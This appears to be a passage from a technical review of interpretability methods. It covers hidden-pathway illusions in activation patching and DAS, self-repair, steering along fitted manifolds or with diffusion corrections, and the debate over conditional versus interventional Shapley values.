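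The circuit with three ReLU units in the previous section shows the strength and the weakness of this approach. In patched case 1, the whole score comes from unit 3, which is always zero for natural class-A activations. Clamping would set unit 3 to zero, and the flip would disappear. In patched case 2, the units have the values 0.25, 0 and 0, as they do for a natural class-A activation. Clamping would change nothing, even though unit 1 reaches 0.25 for a different reason.

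This table gives the range of average AUROCs over the four models and two tasks, counting only successful interventions.

| Detector | Pathways visible in single units | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local-PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' test | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
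| Distance in the later layers | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| HPC, clamping only normally idle neurons | 0.51–1.00 | 0.48–0.58 |
| HPC, clamping all neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC, with local projection before clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

HPC with all neurons clamped scored at least 0.82 whenever the pathway was visible in single units. Part of this success comes from the test's design, because clamping a silent planted unit sets it to zero, which is almost the same operation that defines the ground truth. The hijack and distributed families are a fairer test, and on them the version that clamps only idle neurons scored between 0.51 and 0.77. Checking whether a patch has switched on normally idle units is therefore not enough to tell harmless departures from misleading ones.

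Distance in the later layers scored lower than full clamping in nearly every comparison where single units could reveal the pathway. An activation can be unusual without affecting the decision, and only clamping tests for that effect.

Clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on in-range pathways in the three larger models. If two neurons each range from 0 to 1 but always add up to 1 on natural data, the pair (1, 1) is unnatural, but both values are in range, so clamping leaves it unchanged. Projecting the later activations onto a plane fitted to similar natural activations would move this pair to (½, ½). With this projection added, HPC scored 0.73 to 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task. On Qwen's gender task it scored 0.48, and no other detector was reliably better than chance. Liu and Chen regard in-range pathways as an open problem.

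The scores are also not reliable to two decimal places. The averages give each experimental configuration equal weight. When Liu and Chen pooled the individual interventions instead, the full clamping score on GPT-2's gender task, for pathways visible in single units, fell from 0.83–0.87 to 0.68–0.77. Rerunning one configuration on a different graphics processor reduced wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66 and the clamping score from 0.86 to 0.76. Local-PCA distance scored below chance in both runs.

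### DAS in models with planted pathways

Makelov and colleagues showed that DAS can find a misleading direction. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the models with known hidden pathways to measure how often it uses them. They also trained a restricted version that could not use the 32 directions of greatest variance at the site or the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model. If those directions contain the model's genuine signal, restricted DAS can succeed only by using something else.

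The table covers the silent, hijack and distributed families. An intervention counts as running through a pathway if the pathway supplied more than half of the margin.

| Model and task | DAS successes through pathways | Success rate of restricted DAS | Restricted successes through pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, gender | 90–95% | 12–26% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 81–91% | 16–20% | 76–89% |
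| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 86–97% | 14–18% | 92–98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 95–100% | 8–10% | about 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, agreement | 0.2–7% | 2–3% | 45–80% |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 17–26% | 16–24% | 20–25% |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 46–47% | 22–24% | 50–51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 47–76% | 8–10% | about 100% |

On the gender task, 81% to 100% of DAS successes ran through a planted pathway, so a high success rate was not evidence about the model's own mechanism. The share was much lower on GPT-2's agreement task, where Liu and Chen consider the natural signal strong. In-range pathways also accounted for a smaller share of DAS successes on the gender task, 6% to 25%.

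The problem occurred even when DAS had not been trained on a model with pathways. Liu and Chen took the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model and applied it in the models with pathways, at 0.2 to 4 times normal strength. On the gender task, 31% to 77% of the successes still ran through pathways visible in single units. A direction that is genuine at normal strength can therefore become misleading when an experimenter amplifies it.

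Liu and Chen tried to prevent this in GPT-2 by adding a penalty to the DAS objective that grows as the later MLP activations move away from natural activations with the intended answer. The penalty that Grant and colleagues proposed applies instead to the patched vector itself. On the gender task, Liu and Chen's penalty lowered the success rate of DAS from 94–98% to 87–89%. The share of successes that ran through pathways visible in single units fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, so DAS now succeeded mostly by the natural route.

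The penalty did not fix restricted DAS. Its success rate on the gender task fell from 66% to 17% with hijack pathways, but only from 34.5% to 30% with distributed ones, and at least 92% of the remaining successes still ran through the pathways. The penalty can make DAS prefer the genuine signal when it is available, but restricted DAS has little or no access to that signal. The experiment also did not test whether the penalty keeps unrestricted DAS away from in-range pathways, because in these runs unrestricted DAS did not use them even without the penalty.

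### Unmodified models

Experiments with planted pathways show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Liu and Chen therefore also ran their interventions on the four models without planted pathways, and for every model except Pythia-1.4B they added the task of predicting which of two names comes next. They counted the successful interventions whose HPC was above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural margin.

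Such cases were very rare for standard interventions. Full patching had none in any model or task, and the highest average rates were 0.2% for mean-difference patching and 0.8% for DAS. HPC was also only weakly correlated with local-PCA distance at the site, so interventions that moved an activation further from natural ones were hardly more likely to depend on out-of-range neurons. This suggests that most of this divergence was harmless in the sense that HPC can measure.

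The restricted DAS results in the Pythia models were also reassuring. When Liu and Chen excluded only the DAS direction and the direction of greatest variance, restricted DAS still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples in Pythia-6.9B. None of these 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1, which is evidence against a hidden pathway.

Runs that excluded the four or 32 directions of greatest variance added 1,711 successes, also with no cases. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that a genuine signal can extend well beyond a few main directions, so the success of a restricted search does not by itself indicate an illusion.

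Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On the agreement task, 49 of 154 restricted successes had an HPC above 1 when the direction of greatest variance was excluded, and 47 of 155 did when the top four were excluded. These two counts are probably not independent, since both sets of runs used the same sites and random seeds. On the gender task, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these cases came from interventions at the last token, where ordinary DAS produced only 2 cases in 808 successes.

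The neurons in the Qwen cases are active on natural prompts, but the interventions drove them outside their usual range. The patched vectors were 2.5 to 7 times as far from natural activations as full patches were at the same site, so a simple distance check would have raised suspicion here. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because, without a planted pathway, they have no ground truth to confirm them.

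The low rates for standard interventions don't show that hidden pathways are rare. In the models with planted pathways, an HPC above 1 flagged 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when single units could reveal the pathway, but at most 2.6% when the pathway was in-range. If a tenth of all successes in an unmodified model ran through in-range pathways, the same statistic would flag at most about 0.26% of all successes, which is no higher than some of the rates Liu and Chen observed.

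The test clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it misses pathways through attention or other positions. In the two largest models, it examined only every second later layer. Liu and Chen estimated the natural ranges from the same templated sentences on which they intervened, so a neuron that looks out of range might reach the same values on ordinary web text. The results bear only on claims about a model's natural mechanism, not on claims that a direction is sufficient to control the output.

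### Self-repair

Clamping is itself an intervention that can change how the rest of the model behaves. When researchers remove a component, later components often compensate for part of its effect, which is known as self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 Small on the sentences about Mary and John. Three attention heads normally help to write the correct name to the output. Removing all three lowers the correct name's logit advantage, normally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

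A backup head can look irrelevant in the intact model. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head's effect with and without the three main heads, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows when the main heads are removed. This ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave an AUROC of only about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of those particular heads.

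Self-repair could make HPC too low, because later components may restore an answer after clamping removes a pathway's contribution. Liu and Chen warn that compensation can also make a decision appear, in the test, to depend more on out-of-range neurons than it does.

It is less clear whether a backup is a hidden pathway. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating units are already at work in the intact model. They used pairs of true and false statements and changed an important neuron's activation by degrees. On their scale, λ = 1 is the neuron's natural value, λ = −1 is its value for the opposite statement, and λ = 0 is halfway between. The contribution of a later unit to the correct verdict was close to a straight line,

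E(λ) = E₀ + γλ.

If γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, meaning that it supports the correct verdict more strongly as the neuron's signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units and directions across four models. Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights.

A unit can follow this line and still look dormant. If E₀ is 2 and γ is −2, the unit contributes 4 at λ = −1 and 2 at λ = 0, but nothing at λ = 1. Removing it from the intact model would not change the output, even though it responds to the neuron in the same way at every λ. A unit can therefore have no net effect on the output without being inactive, and only an inactive unit fits Grant and colleagues' definition of a hidden pathway.

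Both preprints on self-repair are from the second half of 2026 and have not been independently replicated. Ahmad and colleagues also claim a linear response only for λ between −1 and 1. The response levels off beyond the opposite statement's value, so measurements within the natural range do not predict the response outside it.

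## Keeping interventions close to natural activations

Researchers can design an intervention so that the altered activations stay near natural ones, instead of checking it afterwards. Liu and Chen used planted pathways to show that staying close does not guarantee that an intervention works through the model's natural mechanism, but large departures can also damage the model's output. Steering is the clearest case because it often moves activations a long way.

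### Straight lines across a circle

Suppose a model's activations for the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. A straight line from Monday to Thursday passes through the inside of the circle. The two days are 154° apart, so the line's midpoint is 0.22 from the centre and 0.78 from the nearest point on the circle. Its distances from the seven days range from 0.81 to 1.22, so it does not clearly represent any of them. A path around the circle would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday.

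The problem grows with the length of the step. Between neighbouring days, the midpoint of the straight line is only 0.10 inside the circle. The problem also depends on the inside of the circle being empty, which researchers have to establish from data.

### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They used 49 questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and took the residual vector at the last token in layer 28 of 32. They reduced the vectors to 64 principal components, averaged the vectors for each correct answer, and drew a smooth closed curve (a cubic spline) through the seven averages. They did the same for months, and fitted open curves for letters of the alphabet and people's ages.

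They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities for the seven days, plus one for all other words. Taking the square root of each probability turns the list into a point on a sphere, and the curve passes through the average point for each day. The distance between an output p and a point q on this curve is

d(p, q) = −log Σ √(p_i q_i),

which is zero if the two are identical.

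Wurgaft and colleagues then steered the model from one average activation to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the fitted curve. They measured the distance from the output to the nearest point on the output curve at each step, then added up the 50 distances.

They also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it, without requiring those activations to lie on the activation curve. An R² of 1 would mean that the activations they found followed the activation curve exactly.

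| Task | Output distance, straight line | Output distance, fitted curve | R², path found from outputs | R², straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Straight-line steering took the outputs about 2.8 times as far from natural outputs as steering along the fitted curve did. Along the curve, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated words were sometimes more likely than any single day.

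For weekdays, though, the distances are small. Divided by 50, they come to 0.019 per step on the straight line and 0.007 on the curve, or overlaps (the sum in the formula) of about 98% and 99%. Most outputs on the straight line must have been close to natural, and only a few steps can have departed far from it. The score doesn't test the order of the days either, since a path that jumped from a typical Monday output to a typical Thursday output would score very well.

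The comparison is also confounded because steering along the curve changed only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of each prompt's activation, while straight-line steering overwrote the whole vector. Some of the straight line's disadvantage may come from losing that information. Steering in a straight line within the same 64 components would separate this effect from the effect of the path's shape.

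The R² in the reverse test counts only the directions in which the curved path extends, so a path could leave that curve in another direction without lowering its score.

### How much the curve depends on the researcher

No question in the weekday task has an answer between Tuesday and Wednesday, so the fitting method determines the curve there by interpolation. An activation on that part of the curve is "on the manifold" but may not resemble any activation that the model produces.

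Which activations count as natural also depends on the choice of prompts. A sentence saying that a meeting is on either Monday or Thursday would plausibly lead a model to split its probability between those two days. That output would be natural for the sentence but far from a curve fitted to arithmetic questions with one right answer. If such sentences also produced activations inside the circle, a straight line through the inside would stay within the natural set.

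Wurgaft and colleagues also compared distances along the two curves and found correlations of 0.89 to 0.999 between activations and outputs. For letters and ages, these correlations are less impressive than they look, because the researchers supplied the order of the points. Even if the average activations for the 91 ages were random points in a high-dimensional space, joining them in order of age would give steps of nearly equal length, so distance along the curve would be almost proportional to the difference in age.

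A similar problem affects their experiment with a network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. They calculated its "output" probabilities for the car's position from distances between activations, so the correlation of 0.99 between the two curves is partly a result of that calculation. The predicted frames are better evidence, because the car moved smoothly when the activations followed the fitted curve, but was blurred or in an ambiguous position when they followed the straight line.

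The method also extends to surfaces. The researchers gave Llama random walks of 2,048 words, in which each word stood for a square on a 5 × 5 grid. Steering along one dimension of the fitted surface hardly changed the position along the other. But they again supplied the coordinates. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested concepts such as refusal or sycophancy, for which nobody knows the right order or even whether a single surface exists.

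### A curve with natural points in between

The problem of empty gaps doesn't arise with numbers, because intermediate values occur naturally. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a curve.

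Sarfati and colleagues steered activations from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700, either in a straight line, by adding a multiple of the difference between the average activations for the two means, or along a spline through the average activations for the means in between. By the time the output's mean reached 500, its standard deviation was much larger than 100 on the straight path, while on the spline it stayed close to 100. They report this difference only in plots.

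The activations came from the final layer, where only a normalisation and a matrix multiplication separate them from the logits. No hidden pathway in a later layer can therefore explain the wider distribution. Nor does it follow from the geometry alone. Apart from a constant, the logit of a number x under a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is −(x − μ)²/2σ². Averaging the logits for means of 300 and 700 gives

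−(x − 500)²/2σ² − constant,

which is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation. If the two activations are equally long, their midpoint is shorter, so normalisation would enlarge the logits and make the distribution narrower.

The widening probably comes from numbers far from the mean, where the model's logits need not follow an exact normal curve. Suppose the logits stop falling at three standard deviations from the mean. The averaged logits at 300, 500 and 700 are then −2.25, −2 and −2.25, so all three numbers are almost equally likely. An intervention can therefore distort an output without activating anything unusual, because the model's logits for improbable answers are imprecise.

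Sarfati and colleagues also steered with linear probes, which are classifiers trained to recognise each mean from the activations. When they steered in a fixed direction from the probe for 300 towards the probe for 700, the standard deviation of the outputs again moved away from 100. Gradually changing direction to follow the probes in between prevented this only for means between about 300 and 500.

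The two steering studies share eight authors, and both are preprints that have not been independently replicated. Their smoother outputs are also weak evidence about how the model computes its answer. By layer 28, Llama 3.1 8B has probably computed most of the answer, so moving along the weekday curve changes the answer without showing how the model adds four days to Monday. Wurgaft and colleagues leave such intermediate steps to future work. They also measured naturalness only from the output, and did not check whether steering pushed later units outside their natural ranges.

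### A learned correction for steered activations

Fitting a curve requires a researcher to know which concept to vary and how its values are ordered. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, need neither. They trained a diffusion model on one billion residual-stream activations from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. For each activation z, they drew a vector of random noise ε and mixed the two:

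z_t = (1 − t)z + tε,

where t is between 0 and 1. The diffusion model learned to predict ε − z from the mixture, which gives the direction from the activation to the noise. Following the opposite direction in small steps turns noise into something like a natural activation.

To correct a steered activation, Luo and colleagues mix it with an equal amount of noise (t = ½) and use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The idea is that the noise hides small unnatural details, which the model replaces with natural ones, while the intended concept is strong enough to survive.

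In the simplified case where natural activations are exactly Gaussian, with standard deviation s along some direction after rescaling, a perfect diffusion model would keep a fraction s/√(s² + 1) of the steering along that direction. It would keep 71% if s = 1, but only 10% if s = 0.1. The correction therefore removes most of a change in directions where natural activations hardly vary, including the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described. But it also weakens the intended change and replaces some of the prompt's information with random variation.

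Luo and colleagues first checked whether vectors generated from pure noise resembled real activations. For the middle layer of Llama 8B, the Fréchet distance between 50,000 generated vectors and 50,000 real ones was 5.93, compared with 2.60 between two sets of real activations and 6.91 for sparse autoencoder reconstructions. The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, so random Gaussian vectors with the right mean and covariance would score as well as real activations, even though GPT-2 responded quite differently to the two in the plateau experiments.

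A more informative test was to add noise to real activations, remove it, and run the rest of Llama on the result. This raised the average next-token loss by 0.051, while using the autoencoder's reconstructions raised it by 0.198. The correction therefore does little harm to activations that are already natural.

To test steering, Luo and colleagues had a language model grade each text on its fluency and how strongly it expressed the intended concept. They varied the steering strength, since stronger steering usually expresses the concept more strongly but makes the text less fluent. The correction improved this trade-off when they steered Llama 8B with 500 autoencoder directions, and when they steered its instruction-tuned version towards evil, sycophantic or hallucinating behaviour. In tests of positive sentiment on Llama 1B, the correction helped most when the steering vector was at least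 as long as a typical activation, and diffusion models trained with more compute did better.

Comparing whole trade-off curves is fairer than comparing results at one strength, because the correction weakens the steering. However, the correction can improve fluency at a given concept score and still leave it poor. In one comparison of evil personas, steering at strength 3.0 with the correction was as fluent as steering at 2.0 without it, but that fluency was only 34 out of 100.

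Very strong steering shifts an activation in a single direction by as much as the activation's own length. The added noise does not hide a shift this large, so the diffusion model has to extrapolate. The diffusion model also treats each token separately, so it can return a vector that would be natural in some web text but not at that position in the given text. Luo and colleagues mention modelling several tokens together as a possible extension. The correction also takes a lot of compute, since the diffusion model for a single layer of Llama 8B has 3.4 billion parameters.

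### Training a patch towards natural activations

Grant and colleagues build the constraint into DAS, using what they call a counterfactual latent loss. Suppose a researcher's hypothesis is that a network stores an object's colour and shape separately. Copying the colour from a red square into a blue circle should then produce an activation that represents a red circle. The researcher collects natural activations for red circles and averages them. If ĥ is the patched activation and h_CL is this average, the loss is

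L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL),

where cos is the cosine similarity. DAS then minimises its usual behavioural loss plus a multiple of L_CL.

In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, small multiples reduced the divergence between patched and natural activations without lowering the accuracy of DAS. The dataset contained few natural examples with the required combinations of values, so Grant and colleagues had to generate more. Generating such examples may be difficult for hypotheses about ordinary text.

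They also tested a version of the loss that applies only to the directions DAS identifies as causal and can replace the behavioural loss entirely. The test used artificial activations with 16 dimensions of noise and two meaningful dimensions that defined ten classes. The earth mover's distance between patched and natural activations along the meaningful dimensions was 0.032 with the behavioural loss alone and 0.007 with the new loss alone. Accuracy was at least 99.7% in both cases.

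Lower divergence was also associated with better transfer. Grant and colleagues divided eight of the classes into a closely spaced group and a widely spaced group, trained DAS on one and tested it on the other. Over 30 training runs, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variance in test accuracy.

The effect was small in absolute terms. In the regression, predicted accuracy falls by 0.34 percentage points for each 0.01 increase in divergence, so a drop in divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 would correspond to a gain of less than one point. The runs used three different combinations of losses, which could have affected divergence and transfer separately. The regression's errors were also far from normally distributed, so a few poor runs may account for much of the relationship.

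The loss also pulls patches towards an average, which may not behave like a natural activation, as with the class-A mean in the three-unit circuit. Averaging only over examples with the same values of every variable reduces this problem only if the remaining variation is simple. The hypothesis under test also determines which examples are averaged together, so a wrong hypothesis can give the patch the wrong target.

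## Arguments for and against restricting an analysis to natural data

Researchers who keep interventions near natural activations, or who study linear regions only around real images, assume that they do not need to explain what a network does elsewhere. Their case rests on three premises:

- training constrains a network only where the data lie, so its behaviour elsewhere is arbitrary;
- an explanation should describe what the network has learned;
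- people will use the network on inputs close to the data.

### What training leaves open

Take a dataset with two features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal and are distributed symmetrically about zero. Three functions agree on every data point:

- f = x₁;
- h = ½x₁ + ½x₂;
- g = x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂).

At (1, −1), which is not in the data, they give 1, 0 and 201. All three have the same training loss, so the data give no reason to prefer one.

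The training procedure, however, favours h. Suppose gradient descent fits w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to the target x₁. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the prediction error times that weight's input. Since the inputs are equal, both weights always change by the same amount, so w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value while w₁ + w₂ approaches 1. If both weights start at zero, the result is h. To end at g, the weights would have to start 201 apart. Weight decay also favours h, because it shrinks the difference between the weights.

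Correlations in real data are rarely perfect, and even a slight imperfection rules out g. Suppose x₁ has a standard deviation of 1 and x₁ − x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.01. The mean squared error of g is then 1, as large as the variance of the target, while that of h is only 0.000025. Training would eliminate g but would give f almost no advantage over h. A more flexible function could still match f near the data and behave like g further away.

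Networks can also apply what they learn to inputs unlike their training data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The transformers predicted the type of the next closing bracket with nearly perfect accuracy on new arrangements and about 75% accuracy on strings nested more deeply than those in training, where guessing among the 20 types would give 5%. Their behaviour outside the training distribution was therefore less reliable but far from arbitrary. The same weights process every string, so training on some strings also shapes the response to others.

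### Dividing credit between correlated features

One possible explanation of f is that its output depends on x₁, the only feature that f reads. Another is that x₁ and x₂ matter equally, since each predicts the output perfectly. Two versions of a standard method, Shapley values, give these two answers.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. When researchers apply them to a model, the players are the features, and the credit for feature i is

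φᵢ = average over all orderings of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here S is the set of features that come before i in the ordering, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known. The model needs a value for every feature, so the researcher must fill in the unknown ones. Conditional Shapley values draw the missing values from data points that match the known features, which keeps every input natural. Interventional Shapley values draw them from the whole dataset regardless of the known features, which breaks the correlation.

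Under the conditional method, knowing either feature of the input (1, 1) determines the other, so the average output is 0 when neither feature is known and 1 when one or both are. Each feature adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so each gets a credit of ½. Under the interventional method, knowing x₂ gives no information about x₁, so x₂ gets no credit for f. For g, the average output is 101 when only x₁ is known and −100 when only x₂ is known.

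| Function | Conditional credit (x₁, x₂) | Interventional credit (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | ½, ½ | 1, 0 |
| h = ½x₁ + ½x₂ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| g = x₁ + 100(x₁ − x₂) | ½, ½ | 101, −100 |

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives a general formula for the interventional credits of a linear function. Each feature's credit is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. For g, the credits at any data point are therefore 101·x₁ and −100·x₂, and the second equals −100·x₁ on the data.

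Conditional values don't show any difference between the three functions, not even whether a function depends on x₂. Interventional values show these differences, but for g they mostly reflect a term that is zero on every data point and that training never constrained.

### The case for conditional values

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for conditional values. If two models agree on all the data, their conditional values are the same, but their interventional values can differ and even be manipulated. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. After retraining, the interventional credit for sex fell to zero, while the conditional credit stayed similar.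 Frye and colleagues conclude that interventional values can hide a bias.

The retrained network might infer sex from other features, and conditional values would help to detect that. But sex would also receive credit if the network used a correlated feature, such as working hours, for its own predictive value rather than as a proxy for sex. Chen and colleagues show this effect in survey data on 25,535 people. They fitted a linear model of five-year mortality without body mass index, which still received conditional credit because it correlates with features the model uses.

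Frye and colleagues also object that interventional values test a model outside its "domain of validity", where it may behave erratically. Their main experiment has 20 features and a hidden variable that is either 0 or 1. All 20 features are close to the hidden value in normal data points, but the first five are close to the opposite value in the 1% that are outliers. They trained an isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, which classified every point correctly. They counted an explanation as correct if the first five features received the most credit. A quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong with very little noise, rising to two-thirds with the most noise. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

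Frye and colleagues attribute the errors to the model's uncontrolled behaviour away from the data, but the interventional method would produce them even with a perfectly behaved model. Combining features from a point near 0 with features from a point near 1 creates a genuine outlier, which the detector correctly flags. The method fails here because it compares the input with a set full of these artificial outliers.

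Making explanations depend only on behaviour on the data also has a drawback. Frye and colleagues show that if a model predicts the true probability of each label y, the conditional v(S) becomes P(y | x_S), the probability of the label given the known features. This formula doesn't depend on the model, so two perfect models receive the same explanation however differently they compute their answers. In a test on survey data about drug use, conditional values for a single model closely matched the average gain in accuracy from adding each feature, which Frye and colleagues measured by training 1,024 separate models. Conditional values therefore show well which features are informative, but they partly describe the data rather than the model.

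### The case for interventional values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, take the opposite position. They use the function f = x₁ with two features that are always equal, and regard any credit for x₂ as an error because f does not depend on it. They also distinguish a feature in the world from the number entered into the model. Two properties of a person may always occur together, but anyone can enter the corresponding numbers in any combination. The model's inputs cause its output, and changing one input while holding the others fixed is a legitimate way to measure that input's effect.

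Janzing and colleagues support this with experiments on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor data. Interventional values came closer to the correct credit, which they define as each feature's weight times its distance from its mean. But the same formula defines interventional values for a linear model. The experiments therefore show that the software estimates those values well, but cannot show that they are the right thing to measure.

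The two methods can disagree even when they use no impossible inputs. Frye and colleagues describe a model in which severely ill patients tend to get more treatment, and treatment slightly lowers the risk of death. Suppose half the patients are severely ill, and 80% of them receive treatment, compared with 20% of the others. Suppose also that the model predicts these risks:

| Patient | Untreated | Treated |
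|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 10% | 8% |
| Severely ill | 50% | 45% |

For a severely ill patient who receives treatment, the conditional value for treatment is a 4.4 percentage point increase in predicted risk, because treated patients are usually sicker. The interventional value is a 1.9 point decrease. All four combinations of severity and treatment occur in the data. Only the interventional value has the same sign as the treatment's effect in the model. The conditional value reflects what receiving treatment indicates about the patient.

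### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether the explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". They trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default on a loan. For each applicant, they ranked the features by interventional and by conditional Shapley values, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much more. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional value is exactly the change that results from setting a feature to its average. The interventional value is still the right measure for applicants who want to know which changes would affect the bank's decision.

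Their second test used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated a response to a drug that depended on 40 of the genes and fitted a lasso model, which tends to select one feature from each correlated group and give the rest zero weight. Conditional values identified more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they also gave credit to genes with zero weight. Interventional values did better for an elastic net, which includes a penalty similar to weight decay and spread its weights over correlated genes. Similarly, weight decay favours h over f, which makes the two kinds of Shapley value agree.

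*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) disputes Chen and colleagues' labels and argues that conditional values are true to both the model and the data. It proposes splitting each feature's credit into a direct, interventional part and an indirect part that comes from dependence on other features. For f, x₂'s credit of ½ would be entirely indirect. Reporting the two parts separately would keep readers from mistaking a correlated feature for one that the model uses.

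*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes another compromise: computing interventional values using only combinations of features that lie on the data manifold. This could remove impossible inputs when x₁ and x₂ are imperfectly correlated, but if they are always equal, no natural combination can distinguish f from h.

Conditional values are also hard to calculate because they require estimates of how the unknown features depend on the known ones, as *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) points out. With 20 features, there are more than a million sets of known features. For the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 activation, exact calculation is infeasible, and the estimates would have the same problems as the measures of distance from natural activations.

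### Structure in the activations that the model does not use

Activation patching resembles the interventional method because it combines part of one activation with the rest of another. Some interpretability methods avoid such combinations by analysing only natural activations. But these activations also reflect structure in the data that the model may not use.

In the example with x₁ = x₂, all the data vary along the direction (1, 1), which principal component analysis would find. The function f depends only on the input's component along (1, 0), which is 45° from (1, 1), while g depends only on the component along (101, −100), which is almost perpendicular to (1, 1), at 89.7°. An analysis of the data alone cannot identify either direction.

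Bushnaq and Chughtai (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, make this argument about language models. They distinguish features of the activations, which describe patterns in the recorded vectors, from features of the model, which its later computations use. Suppose a model's two inputs always lie on a complicated curve, but the model treats them as independent. A researcher studying the activations would find the curve and might assume that the model uses it. Real text contains far more regularities than any model can learn to use, and many will be visible in the model's activations. Some GPT-2 units are nearly exclusive on Wikipedia text, and this may partly be a regularity of the same kind, since it depends on the inputs as well as the weights.

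Another of their examples has four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. A sparse autoencoder with four directions would learn one for each object, because then only one has to be active at a time, whereas separate directions for colours and shapes would need two. If the model's later layers use colour and shape separately, the autoencoder has found the wrong features, and the mistake is not detectable from the activations alone.

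Some evidence suggests that interpretable patterns do not require a trained model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated scores for sparse autoencoder features do not separate trained models from models with random weights. These scores measure how well a written description predicts when a feature is active. A feature can therefore have a clear description because of regularities in the text, even if the model has learned nothing.

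Commenters on the post question whether the problem is as serious as its title suggests. One suggestion is to change a feature during a run and check whether the output changes as expected. This test would help identify patterns that the model ignores, but a direction that is merely close to a genuine feature could also pass it. Because the test is an intervention, hidden pathways could also make its results misleading. Another argument in the replies is that it would already be valuable to know that a model represents "red" and "square", even without knowing how it combines them. Bushnaq and Chughtai agree that their argument does not prove that the approach will fail.

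Another argument for using data is that someone who knows every weight of a classifier that separates A from B still cannot tell whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are. The same weights could be harmless on one kind of input and dangerous on another.

Gradients combine the data with information about the model. Bushnaq and Chughtai describe a layer in which ten hidden units together approximate x². The next layer depends on only one direction in the ten-dimensional space, and ordinary analysis of the activations would probably miss it. A commenter points out that the gradient of the output with respect to the activations gives this direction immediately. In the earlier example, the gradient at every data point is (1, 0) for f and (101, −100) for g. Gradients therefore identify what a function depends on without moving far from the data. However, they still measure the effect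 of changes that never occur in the data, so they include g's unconstrained term.

### Explanations that fail on new text

Restricting an analysis to natural data also assumes that people will use the network on inputs close to that data. This assumption is unsafe if some users choose inputs to cause failures. Ordinary users can also type a glitch token, or text unlike the sample that a researcher studied.

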